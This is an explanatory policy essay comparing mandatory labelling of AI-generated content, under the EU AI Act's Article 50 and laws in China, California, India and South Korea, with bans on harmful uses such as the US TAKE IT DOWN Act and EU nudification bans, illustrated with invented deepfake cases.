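# Mandatory labels for AI-generated content compared with bans on harmful uses

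## The two kinds of rule and the content they govern

Generative AI systems produce images, speech, video and text on request, and they have been available to billions of people since about 2022. Most of what people make with them harms nobody. The worry is about content that deceives or humiliates people or is used to steal from them, and above all about deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos, generated or altered with AI, that resemble something real and would falsely appear authentic.

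Lawmakers have responded to AI-generated content in two main ways. A disclosure mandate requires someone to identify content as AI-generated or AI-altered, either to people or to software. A use ban forbids a harmful act done with AI, or a tool made for that act, whether or not anyone labels the output.

Both disclosure mandates and use bans carry penalties, so a mandate is not simply the gentler option. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine for breaking the labelling rules of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. The two kinds of law differ in the effect of a truthful label. Someone who properly labels a deepfake satisfies a disclosure mandate but can still violate a use ban. For example, the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation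 of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) says that when someone reports a labelled deepfake as possible child sexual abuse material, the platform must disregard the label and judge the image's legality under criminal law alone.

Officials enforcing a disclosure mandate have to determine how someone made the content, while those enforcing a use ban have to determine what someone did with it. In *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, a paper on watermarking policy, Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) explain that the question of origin attracts governments because it looks narrow and technical and lets them avoid disputes about content moderation and whom to trust. They also cite critics who object that answering it doesn't settle which uses of AI, or of fakery in general, are legitimate and which are harmful.

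### Three cases

Three invented cases show how different the two questions can be. A comedian posts an AI video in which a serving finance minister sings an apology for the budget. A student uses a nudification tool, an app that turns an ordinary picture of a person into a nude or sexual one, on a classmate's holiday photograph and sends the result around the school. A caller clones a woman's voice from clips she posted online, then phones her retired father and, pretending to be her in tears, asks him to wire money for bail.

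Each causes harm in a different way. The comedian's video misleads viewers who think it is real, and telling them it is fake would undo most of the damage. The picture of the classmate hurts her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. The phone call depends entirely on a false belief, but only the caller is in a position to correct it, and the caller profits from it.

### Who has to disclose, and by what means

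A legislature that wants disclosure must decide who is responsible for it. It can oblige the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market; the deployer, which uses the system in a professional capacity; or the platform where the public encounters the content.

The AI Act requires providers to give their systems' output a machine-readable mark, which people may not be able to perceive, and to make a means of detection available. The European Commission does not accept a mark that nobody can check. Deployers must label deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear without special tools, so an advertising agency cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. The Act puts no such duty on platforms that merely carry other people's content, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve the marks. The Digital Services Act, a separate law governing online platforms, lists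 prominent marking of deceptive fakes among the measures the largest platforms may take against systemic risks. That measure covers fakes whether or not they were made with AI.

American legislators have mostly placed the duty to disclose on users. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, analysed 43 bills and laws from 2022 to the start of 2025, all American except the AI Act. Twenty-six place disclosure duties on users and 14 on providers. The duties on users always apply to a particular setting, most often elections and political advertising, while the duties on providers cover a model's output in general. Both approaches have drawbacks. Users are numerous, hard to police, and entitled to some anonymity and freedom of expression. Providers are fewer, but once a company releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, other people can host altered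 copies, and it becomes unclear who is responsible for unmarked output.

"User" is also a broader term than "deployer". The AI Act excludes personal, non-professional activity, and the European Commission confirms that the Act does not cover a private person who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. The Act does apply once the person regularly earns money from the activity.

Disclosure takes three main forms. A watermark is a pattern inside the content, such as a slight bias in word choice or pixel values, that a detector can find. The detector estimates the probability that unmarked content would show the same pattern by chance. Developers try to make the pattern survive editing.

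Provenance metadata is a signed record of how a file was made that travels with the file. The main standard is C2PA, also called Content Credentials, which a coalition of news organisations, technology companies and publishers supports. The cryptographic signature lets anyone confirm that the record is genuine, which gives firmer assurance than a watermark. However, Susser and colleagues point out that a user can easily strip the whole record from a file before posting it.

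A visible label is a notice that the viewer sees or hears, such as a caption, a spoken announcement or the small ghost icon that Snapchat puts on images from its AI. It needs no software, but it helps only if people notice and understand it.

Lawmakers often use the word "watermark" without distinguishing between these. Fábrega and colleagues found five bills that use the term without defining it. They also found a Pennsylvania bill whose "watermark" seems to be a visible label, since it would have to cover 30% of the content at an opacity of at least 50%.

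### What a ban can forbid

Bans on harmful uses can apply to much the same parties as labelling rules. The most familiar kind makes a person's act an offence, such as making or sharing a sexual image of someone who did not agree to it. A court then looks at what the accused did, to whom, and often with what intent.

A legislature can instead prohibit the tool, for instance by making it illegal to offer a nudification app. Enforcement then starts with the supplier, before there is any particular victim, and there are far fewer suppliers than users. Defining which tools the ban covers is hard, because a general image editor may be able to do the same thing as an app built only for that purpose.

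The remaining form is a takedown duty, which requires a platform to remove unlawful content, usually within a fixed time after a report. Nobody has to find out who made the content, which matters when the maker is anonymous or abroad. But a takedown duty applies only after publication, and it depends on other rules to define what is unlawful. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires hosting services to process notices of illegal content, while other laws define what is illegal.

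Some rules are worded as bans but work as disclosure mandates. For example, a law that forbids deceptive election deepfakes unless they carry a disclaimer allows them if they are truthfully labelled. Other bans support labelling, such as those in seven of the bills that Fábrega and colleagues studied, which would forbid anyone to remove a disclosure.

### The cases under each kind of rule

A comedian who makes a living from videos like the one of the singing minister is a deployer under the AI Act and has to work out whether that video is a deepfake. The European Commission counts an AI video of someone resembling a politician, giving a speech to an audience, as a deepfake, whatever the maker intended. The maker must also allow for foreseeable viewers who are easier to mislead, such as children. If the work is evidently satirical, the comedian must still disclose that it is AI-generated,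 but may do so in a way that does not spoil its display or enjoyment. If viewers might miss the joke, the ordinary label is required. A court applying a ban on deceptive political deepfakes would have much more to decide, including whether the video asserts anything false, whether the comedian meant voters to believe it, and whether punishment is compatible with free speech. A mistake by that court would silence a critic of the government, while a mistake about the label would leave the comedian with a caption or a fine.

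In the case of the classmate's photograph, labeling is the rule that fits poorly. The student acted privately and so owes no label under the AI Act. The company behind the app does have to mark its images, and a mark could help the classmate prove that the picture is fake, but it does nothing about the humiliation. Fábrega and colleagues also count ten bills that cover only content that falsely appears real, and they note that obvious fakes, including pornographic deepfakes, can then escape the disclosure rule. A ban fits the injury better because it depends on whether people can identify her, whether she consented, and whether the student made or shared the image, not on whether anyone was fooled. Prosecutors can pursue the student, regulators can pursue the app, and the classmate can demand that any platform hosting the picture remove it.

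Under the European Commission's wording, someone who regularly earns money from voice-cloning scams would seem to be a deployer with a duty to tell the father that the voice is artificial, though no one expects a scammer to comply. The provider's hidden mark is more likely to help, but the Commission accepts that providers need to supply a detection result only when someone decides to verify the content and opens the detection tool. A frightened parent on the telephone is unlikely to do that. A court applying a conduct rule would ask whether the caller lied to get money. Fraud law already covered such lies before voice cloning existed, so a new ban would add something only if it reached further, for example to the cloning itself or to the firm that sold the software.

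### Rules that inform and rules that forbid

Legislators faced the same choice over loans, food and cars long before generative AI. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen disclosure systems and compared disclosure with ordinary regulation, in which a government sets a standard for acceptable behaviour and punishes departures from it. Under what they call targeted transparency, the government requires organisations to publish comparable facts and lets the public decide how to use them. People who understand the facts can then choose differently, and organisations that notice can improve what they sell, but neither group has to act.

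Their most encouraging case is the rollover rating that the United States introduced by law for new cars after a series of fatal accidents. In 2001 thirty models scored only one or two stars out of five. By 2005 only one did, although publicity about the deaths was also pushing manufacturers to improve. Their examples of failure include the annual reports on tap water, which are full of technical terms and up to a year out of date. Washington residents read in these reports that their water was safe, when officials had known for years that it contained lead.

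An AI label fits awkwardly in this family because it identifies how something was made, whereas a star rating ranks cars by a particular danger. A children's cartoon and a forged confession may both be "made with AI". The closest match among the eighteen systems is the EU's labelling of genetically modified food, which also reports a yes-or-no fact about how a product was made. Disclosure also depends on the discloser having something to lose when the public turns away, as an advertiser does but the man using the cloned voice, who has no reputation to protect, does not.

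Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, reject mandated disclosure almost entirely. After surveying research on loan terms, medical consent and contract fine print, they conclude that it chronically fails because success takes "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, disclosers and the public. In *Defending Disclosure*, a reviewer in The Regulatory Review replied that they overreach and ignore many settings where disclosure seems to work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence also comes largely from long documents given to people facing difficult choices. An AI label is a few words, so information overload should be less of a problem.

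Another of their charges, that disclosure drives out better regulation, carries over more easily. Susser and colleagues fear something similar from watermarks, which are cheap enough to let policymakers show that they have responded while putting off the harder questions. But Congress chose rollover ratings in 2000, when there was no immediate agreement on a minimum safety standard, and in 2005 it ordered regulators to write one. Fung and colleagues credit the ratings with helping to end a generation of industry lobbying against such a standard. One case cannot settle the matter, but it shows that a disclosure rule need not displace a conduct rule.

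*Targeting Transparency*, a later article by the same three authors, observes that governments turn to disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. Their book adds that disclosure suits problems on which people's preferences differ widely. Congress, for example, could hardly outlaw saturated fat, so it required nutrition labels. Satire is a similar problem, since some viewers want it and others do not, and few would trust a government to forbid it. The classmate's picture is unacceptable whatever people's preferences are. A conduct rule already covers the phone call, and the difficulty is catching the caller.

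## The case for mandatory disclosure and the laws that require it

Supporters of mandatory disclosure argue that people have a right to know whether a machine made what they see or hear, even when the content does them no harm. The European Commission says this knowledge helps people make informed decisions, and it lists autonomy, dignity and freedom of thought among the values that the AI Act's transparency rules uphold. On this view, someone who confides for weeks in a chatbot she believes is human has been wronged even if its advice was good.

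Under a disclosure mandate, officials also do not have to decide what is true or harmful. The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) describes Article 50, the AI Act's transparency article, as requiring openness about AI rather than restricting it. An inspector checking a provider's marks has to establish only that the output carries a mark and that a detector can find it. The Commission says that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. Enforcing such a rule therefore gives a government little power to suppress opinions or trace their authors.

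This argument is weaker for visible labels. A deployer has to judge whether a video would falsely appear "authentic or truthful", and the Commission interprets truthfulness to include whether the facts shown are correct. People can also dispute whether satire is evident or whether a text concerns the public interest. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects legal uncertainty to last until regulators have developed an enforcement practice.

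Disclosure also has an advantage in timing. A prosecutor usually needs a harmful act before starting a case, while a provider's mark is in the file from the moment the system produces it. A fact-checker can test a suspicious clip on the day it appears, without knowing who made it or why. The marks can also help deployers label content. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group, told the drafters of the EU's code of practice that labelling by deployers is often infeasible unless providers build several layers of marks into their systems. For example, an advertising agency that receives a clip from a freelancer may have no other way of learning that the clip needs a label.

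Labelling leaves the content up, and Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, describes it as a compromise between free expression and protection against deception. Platforms' reports suggest that they favour removal. In the EU database where platforms explain their moderation decisions, Sekwenz found about 153 million entries for synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026. About 130 million reported a removal, 19 million a demotion and only 1.4 million a label. Supporters of mandatory labels can read this as a warning that platforms will remove AI content if labelling is not the normal response. But Facebook supplied 118 million of the entries, platforms may have removed some items for reasons unrelated to their being synthetic, and the database may miss many labels.

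Supporters also argue that encouragement without a law is not enough. Fábrega and colleagues expect companies to put other financial priorities ahead of marking unless someone outside presses them, because marks may discourage people from using their tools. Their example is OpenAI, which reportedly decided in 2024 not to watermark ChatGPT's text, partly because usage might fall. A copywriter who passes off AI text as her own has a reason to switch to a rival that doesn't mark its output, and requiring every provider to mark would remove that rival's advantage. Marks also become more informative as more companies use them. While only some image generators add them, a viewer can infer almost nothing about a picture's origin from a missing mark.

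The coalition of companies behind C2PA wrote its standard voluntarily. Labeling text is harder, because many users have a reason to hide that AI wrote it, and here the law does seem to have made a difference. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had signed the EU's code and begun to watermark the output of its model Claude in every country. One company's decision is thin evidence, but supporters had predicted this effect, and it reached users whose own governments don't require watermarks.

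### What Article 50 requires

The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the current wording, as amended in July 2026. The article places two duties on providers and two on deployers.

Article 50(1) requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or if the law authorises the system for detecting or prosecuting crimes, unless the public uses it to report crimes. The Commission counts only a genuine two-way exchange as direct interaction, so the duty covers chatbots and companion robots but not spam filters.

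*EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, sets out the stricter rule for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or buying. An agent must disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. This could matter to the retired father who hears his daughter's cloned voice on the telephone. If an AI system conducts the conversation, its provider should have designed it to disclose that it is AI. If the caller types or speaks the words and uses AI only to produce the voice, the father is probably not interacting with an AI system in the Commission's sense, so Article 50(1) would not require disclosure to him.

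Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text. Their technical solutions must meet four standards, which the Commission defines. An effective solution lets people tell the provider's output from other content. A reliable one does so accurately in normal conditions, and a robust one still does so after common alterations and deliberate attacks. An interoperable one works with other providers' systems.

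These requirements apply only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost and the state of the art. A provider need not adopt a technique that is still experimental. But the Commission treats feasibility as an objective matter, so a provider cannot call an available technique infeasible because it lacks the resources to use it.

The Commission does not require marks on source code, very short strings such as image captions, messages that pass only between machines, or intermediate material in film and game production. More people will benefit from the exception for standard editing, which also covers systems that do not substantially alter what the user supplied. The test is whether the meaning, style or intent has changed, regardless of how many pixels have. The Commission exempts spelling correction, translation, red-eye removal and the colouring of black-and-white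 film. Providers must mark summaries of a text, face swaps, and pictures edited to remove a person in a way that changes the meaning.

Open-source systems must comply with Article 50 like any others. The article covers systems, not models, and the Commission only encourages developers who publish just a model to build in marks. A company that turns the model into a product must mark its output. Someone who downloads the model and runs it at home puts nothing on the market, so they could generate unmarked images without anyone having broken Article 50(2).

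Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. It does not concern generated content.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes. The Commission includes invented people, places and events that could plausibly exist, since these can also deceive, but excludes implausible scenes such as elephants driving cars. An AI image that makes a product look better than it is counts as a deepfake, but an advertisement showing a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape does not, as long as it does not mislead buyers about the car. Special effects in films usually need no label because audiences expect them, but a digital replica of a dead actor does need one.

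The lighter form of disclosure allowed for the comedian's satire also covers other evidently artistic, creative or fictional works. If a work is partly informative and partly creative, the ordinary label applies.

Article 50(4) also covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. It makes a large exception for text that has undergone human review or editorial control, provided someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission wants the review to include at least fact-checking, and does not accept a grammar check or a review by another AI system. The duty to label returns if anyone uses AI to rewrite the substance after an editor has signed off.

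A newspaper may therefore print an AI-written article without telling its readers, provided an editor has checked it. This is hard to reconcile with a right to know what one is reading. The rule makes more sense as a way to ensure accountability, because readers can hold the editor responsible for mistakes. Only unreviewed text needs a label, and websites that publish such text in bulk are probably the least willing to add one.

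### The private maker of deepfakes

Only deployers must visibly label content, and people using AI for personal, non-professional activity do not count as deployers. In June 2026, working from the draft guidelines, Garina thought that individuals who publicly spread deepfakes on matters of public interest might still have to disclose them, but the final guidelines make no such exception.

Like the student with the classmate's photograph, people who make hoaxes or political fakes as a hobby therefore don't have to label them. In the Commission's example, a family need not label a Christmas card with deepfakes on it, but the provider of the AI system must still mark it. No one has to put a notice where viewers of a private person's fake would see it. Like a platform, a broadcaster that only shows such a fake is not a deployer, although other laws may require the broadcaster to add a label.

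The exclusion makes sense because few people would want regulators inspecting what families do with their photographs. But the Commission also applies it to public posts, so many of the people whose fakes prompted the law do not have to label them.

### Dates, fines and the Code of Practice

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking duty in Article 50(2), but got no extra time for the notice in Article 50(1). Deployers had no grace period. Nobody has to label older deepfakes retroactively, but AI-generated text from before that date needs a label if a deployer publishes it afterwards and no exception applies.

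Fines are capped at 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent also took effect on 2 December, with fines capped at 35 million euros or 7% of turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National authorities do most of the enforcement of Article 50, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them.

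The guidelines of 20 July 2026 give the Commission's interpretation of the article, and most of the examples above come from them. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Code of Practice of 10 June, written by six independent experts, explains how companies can comply. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, it is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act.

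In practice, the Code is likely to become the standard for everyone. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed it as adequate, so regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow it. A company that does not sign has to show that its own measures are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and can expect more requests for information.

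The Code's main technical demand is layered marking. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's account of the final text, providers will in practice need at least two kinds of machine-readable mark, because no single technique meets all four standards. The usual pair is digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, which can remain after someone has stripped the metadata. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, concludes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the Code's description of the metadata.

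Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the rule requires only a watermark, and only for passages longer than 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). A text watermark is a bias in word choice that is detectable only over many words. Much of what people post on social media is too short for the rule to apply.

Providers must normally offer their detectors free of charge, with unlimited access for regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers. At present, someone checking a suspicious picture may have to try each company's detector in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They could do this through a common way of sending queries, a readable tag in the content that identifies the right detector, or a shared detector.

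Article 50 does not forbid anyone to remove a mark. The Code partly fills this gap. According to IPTC, signatories agree to keep existing metadata marks, as far as technically feasible, when their systems transform marked content, and to forbid their users to strip metadata. That ban binds only the signatories' own customers, so it does not cover anyone else who saves a marked picture from social media and removes the metadata with ordinary software.

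The Code offers deployers three icons: one for fully generated content, one for modified content, and a basic one that can lead to further details. Deployers may use an equivalent label instead. In the drafters' tests with users in several member states, icons with an explicit word such as "modified" were more noticeable and clearer. The Code also encourages providers to build in an option for applying a visible label, which private users could choose as well (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

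The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories to the Code, updated on 18 November, has 266 names, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of the 266, 103 signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed as providers. Amazon, Adobe, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list, but Article 50 still binds them if they offer generative systems in the EU. Supporters wanted a statute behind the Code so that companies that did not sign would still have legal duties.

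### Four other designs

China, California, India and South Korea accept much the same argument but divide the work differently.

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025 and places duties on generation services, platforms and users. Companies that offer generation services must put a visible or audible label on output that could confuse the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell viewers that the content is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated (because the uploader said so), or suspected by the platform of being AI-generated. Users who post AI content must declare it, whether or not they are professionals.

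Article 10 of the Measures also forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. A user may ask a company for output without the visible label, but the company must first explain the user's duty to label it and then keep a record of the request for at least six months. This record links a person to a piece of content, the kind of link the European Commission tells providers to keep out of their marking systems.

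California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer users an optional visible label and supply a free detection tool. The law does not cover text. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled the hidden disclosure, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A 2025 amendment moved the law's starting date from January 2026 to 2 August 2026. From 2027, the amendment also requires large platforms to show users the provenance data they find and bars them from knowingly removing it.

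In February 2026, India added labelling requirements for realistic synthetic audio, images and video to its rules for online intermediaries. Services with generation tools must add a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier, and they may not let users remove either. The largest social media platforms must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label the post accordingly. The government dropped a requirement in an earlier draft that the label cover at least a tenth of the picture.

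South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, puts the duty to disclose on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. They must tell customers in advance that a product uses generative AI and identify its output as AI-generated. Output that people could easily mistake for reality must carry a notice they will clearly recognise, though the notice on art can be less intrusive. The Act does not bind those who only use such a product, even professionally. An advertising agency that makes a deepfake with someone else's tool would have to label it in the EU, but not under the Korean Act.

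| Law | Who must act | Content | Visible or hidden mark | Removing marks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Providers and professional deployers | Audio, images, video and text | Hidden from providers, visible from deployers | Not forbidden by the Act; the Code adds contract terms | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| China, labelling measures | Providers, platforms and users | Audio, images, video, text and virtual scenes | Both | Forbidden to everyone if malicious | Set by other laws |
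| California, AI Transparency Act | Large providers; platforms from 2027 | Audio, images and video | Hidden; visible at the user's choice | Licensees must keep the marking function; platforms may not knowingly strip data from 2027 | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
| India, 2026 rules | Services with generation tools; the largest platforms | Realistic audio, images and video | Both | Services may not allow it | Loss of legal immunity for users' content |
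| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI businesses | Output of generative AI | Visible notice for realistic fakes; hidden marks allowed for other output | Not forbidden by the Act | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |

The laws differ most in how they treat a private person who posts a deepfake. China and India reach that person through the platform, which a deepfake usually needs to find an audience. The EU and South Korea do not cover private posters, and California relies on marks that platforms will have to show from 2027. A supporter who cares chiefly about the viewer's right to know should prefer the Chinese or Indian design, because it puts a notice in front of the viewer even when the maker is an amateur. But that design requires platforms to judge the origin of what people upload, and in China they must attach a public notice to a post even if they only suspect that it is AI-generated.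 Supporters who valued disclosure because it kept officials and companies out of such judgements may prefer the European design, even though it does not cover private posters.

The penalties differ just as widely. Thirty million won is a small sum for a large company, and the Korean government has said it will impose no fines for at least the first year. India's sanction could cost a platform far more, since a platform that loses immunity may have to defend lawsuits over what its users post. California's penalty accrues daily, so a provider that ignored the law for a year could owe more than 1.8 million dollars for a single continuing violation.

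China has the longest record of enforcement. In February 2026 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced that it had penalised thousands of accounts for posting unlabelled AI content. The EU's labelling duty mostly does not cover people who post such content. The EU's marking duty has applied to most existing systems only since 2 December 2026, and Garina expects much to depend on how national authorities assess compliance.

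## The case for banning harmful uses and the laws that do so

Supporters of use bans focus on what wronged the victim. A truthful label on the classmate's photograph would not have lessened the humiliation. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, makes this argument in the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. She calls deepfake nudes made without consent a form of violence and says that neither removing them afterwards nor being transparent about them is "nearly enough".

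Lisinska and Castro, in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, extend the argument beyond sexual images. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, they point out that policymakers want labels mostly because they fear disinformation, imitations that infringe intellectual property, and deepfakes used for fraud or abuse. They argue that labels on all AI content would do little about any of these. The harm in each case comes from how someone uses the content, and most AI content is harmless.

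The second argument for bans is that people who intend harm will not label their content. In early 2024 criminals in Hong Kong used AI to impersonate a company's chief financial officer on a video call, and a finance worker sent them 25 million dollars. A law requiring them to label the call would not have stopped them. This argument is stronger against visible labels than against hidden marks added by the AI provider, which don't need the criminal's cooperation. However, a criminal can look for a tool that adds no mark.

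Honest users do comply, so the burden falls on them. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, wrote in August 2026 that the EU's marking rule was aimed at a threat that never really materialised. He uses AI to review and edit his articles, though not to write them. He objects that a watermark shows only whether AI was used, not how, and gives a detector to people who are hostile to any use of AI. The EU's code does not require marks on text that a model only tidied up, but Anthropic marks that text too, partly because it is difficult to separate from text the model wrote. His expectation of false accusations was a prediction, because he was writing in the month that Anthropic's watermark arrived.

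Labelling mandates can burden developers too. *The Deepfake Challenge* (Ball, 2024), a study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, examines a California bill that passed the state Assembly unanimously but never became law. The bill would have required watermarks that were "difficult to remove", without defining the phrase. It would also have required AI developers of every size to supply a detection tool and test it against attackers. Ball notes that individual graduate students maintain some of the open-source projects the bill would have covered.

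The third argument is that the law already forbids much of the conduct. Ball observes that in many of the best-known deepfake cases, prosecutors charged the suspects under existing laws. Rules against conduct such as fraud also still apply when the technology changes, whereas a law that prescribes a technical standard can keep that standard from improving.

Ball's own survey shows the limits of this argument. Some American states recognise no right of privacy or no right to control the use of one's likeness. Others protect only public figures, cover only commercial misuse, or leave out the voice. The classmate is a private person and nobody is selling her picture, so in some states she might have had no claim. Ball therefore concludes that many states need a new law. Existing law covers the telephone scam much better than it covers the photograph.

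### How far a ban should reach

People who prefer bans to labels disagree about which people and acts the bans should cover. Ball would punish only those who provably distribute a deepfake with malicious or deceptive intent. He would not make it a crime to create one or hold toolmakers liable. He cites Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act as a mistake because it allows lawsuits over tools whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's likeness or voice without authorisation. In one sense, he says, the primary purpose of almost every generative system is to produce content that seems human-made, so the test is hard to apply.

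Ball would still impose some duties on companies. He would require the largest platforms to remove malicious fakes within perhaps ten business days of a victim's request, and would protect them from liability if they did. He also wants courts and state agencies to run watermark detectors on documents that people submit under penalty of perjury, and to treat a positive result as a reason to investigate further.

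Lisinska and Castro give labels a larger role. They want governments to encourage voluntary provenance metadata on all online content, including what people make without AI, alongside targeted rules for particular abuses.

Masnick is the most sceptical of the group, because he also distrusts bans that target a tool. His Techdirt article *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) covers a new Minnesota law against nudification technology and the suit that Elon Musk's company xAI brought to block it. He calls nudification apps bad and thinks people should shun those who use them, but he considers the law far too broad to survive under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He contrasts it with an earlier Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images without consent, which the state's Supreme Court upheld in 2020 because it targeted a narrow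 class of harmful images and exempted cases unlikely to cause harm.

The European Commission draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. It reasons that if the injury occurs as soon as the picture exists and circulates, punishing the distributor comes too late, so the law should stop the tool. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a legislature can define the dangerous tool without also covering ordinary software.

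An episode in early 2026 strengthened the case for acting against tools. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated countless sexualised deepfakes of real people, including children, on the social network X, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Paul Weiss lists formal investigations by the European Commission, two British regulators and the Irish data protection authority into AI-generated sexual images such as Grok's. When Ball wrote in October 2024, he could fairly say that misuse was rarer than experts had predicted, and he was thinking of tools with filters against deepfakes of specific people. Grok was a mass-market product whose safeguards had failed to stop a great deal of abuse.

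### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main American law follows Ball's approach more closely than Virkkunen's. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, created criminal offences for publishing intimate images and required platforms to take them down. The offences applied immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

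The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish online an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. It covers both authentic images and "digital forgeries", meaning images that are made or altered with AI or other software and that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended to cause, or did cause, psychological, financial or reputational harm. The offence does not apply if the image is a matter of public concern, or if the person voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.

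The TAKE IT DOWN Act has a separate offence for images of minors. It requires that the publisher intend to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire, according to *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which campaigned for the law. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish such images is also a crime.

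The offences cover only publication. A student who made the picture but kept it on a phone would not have broken this law, though other laws might apply, especially if the classmate is under 18. Sending it around the school probably would break it, since the student presumably meant to humiliate her, but a court might have to decide whether private messages count as publishing.

Supporters of bans say that a label should make no difference, but the Act's definition of a digital forgery covers only material that looks authentic "when viewed as a whole". A caption beneath a picture does not change the picture itself, but a defendant who had printed "FAKE" across the whole image could at least argue that no reasonable person would mistake it for a photograph. The courts may well reject that argument, since it would be odd for a conspicuous label to be a defence to an offence meant to protect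 people from humiliation.

The takedown duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host content from their users. Guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the consumer protection agency that enforces the duty, includes messaging and image-sharing services among them. Platforms must offer a clear way to request removal, and they must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. The duty covers both real and fake images. Platforms that fail to comply can face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

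Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that the Act requires "reasonable efforts" to find identical copies but does not make clear what those are. The Act's deadline is much shorter than Ball's ten business days, and critics fear it will lead platforms to remove lawful material.

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the duty on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints. A week earlier, its chairman had written to fifteen large companies, including Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. On 20 May it sent warnings to twelve companies that offer nudification tools. The Act does not prohibit such tools, so the FTC objected instead that the companies appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. The FTC stated in its letter that this was not a formal finding of a violation. This approach puts indirect pressure on toolmakers, and it works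 only if the company counts as a platform. An app that delivers each picture to its user and hosts nothing might not count.

The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, tells victims what to do once the 48 hours have passed. The agency's enforcement depends heavily on such reports because outsiders cannot easily see when a platform received a request.

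Criminal cases have also begun. Orrick reports that federal prosecutors in New York have made two arrests. In June 2026, the Justice Department seized web domains used to publish forged sexual images, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, was sentenced to fifteen years in September. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that Strahler had stalked and threatened several women and had sent them or posted online both real and AI-generated sexual images. He pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries under the Act, and also to cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. Given the Act's maximum sentences, the other offences probably account for most of the fifteen years.

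The case supports the argument from existing law, since prosecutors could have jailed Strahler for stalking without any statute on deepfakes. It also supports Ball's point about gaps. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes criminal deepfake rules in almost every state, but Cole notes that Ohio has no law specifically on deepfakes. Without the federal Act, the forged images of adults might have counted only as part of the harassment.

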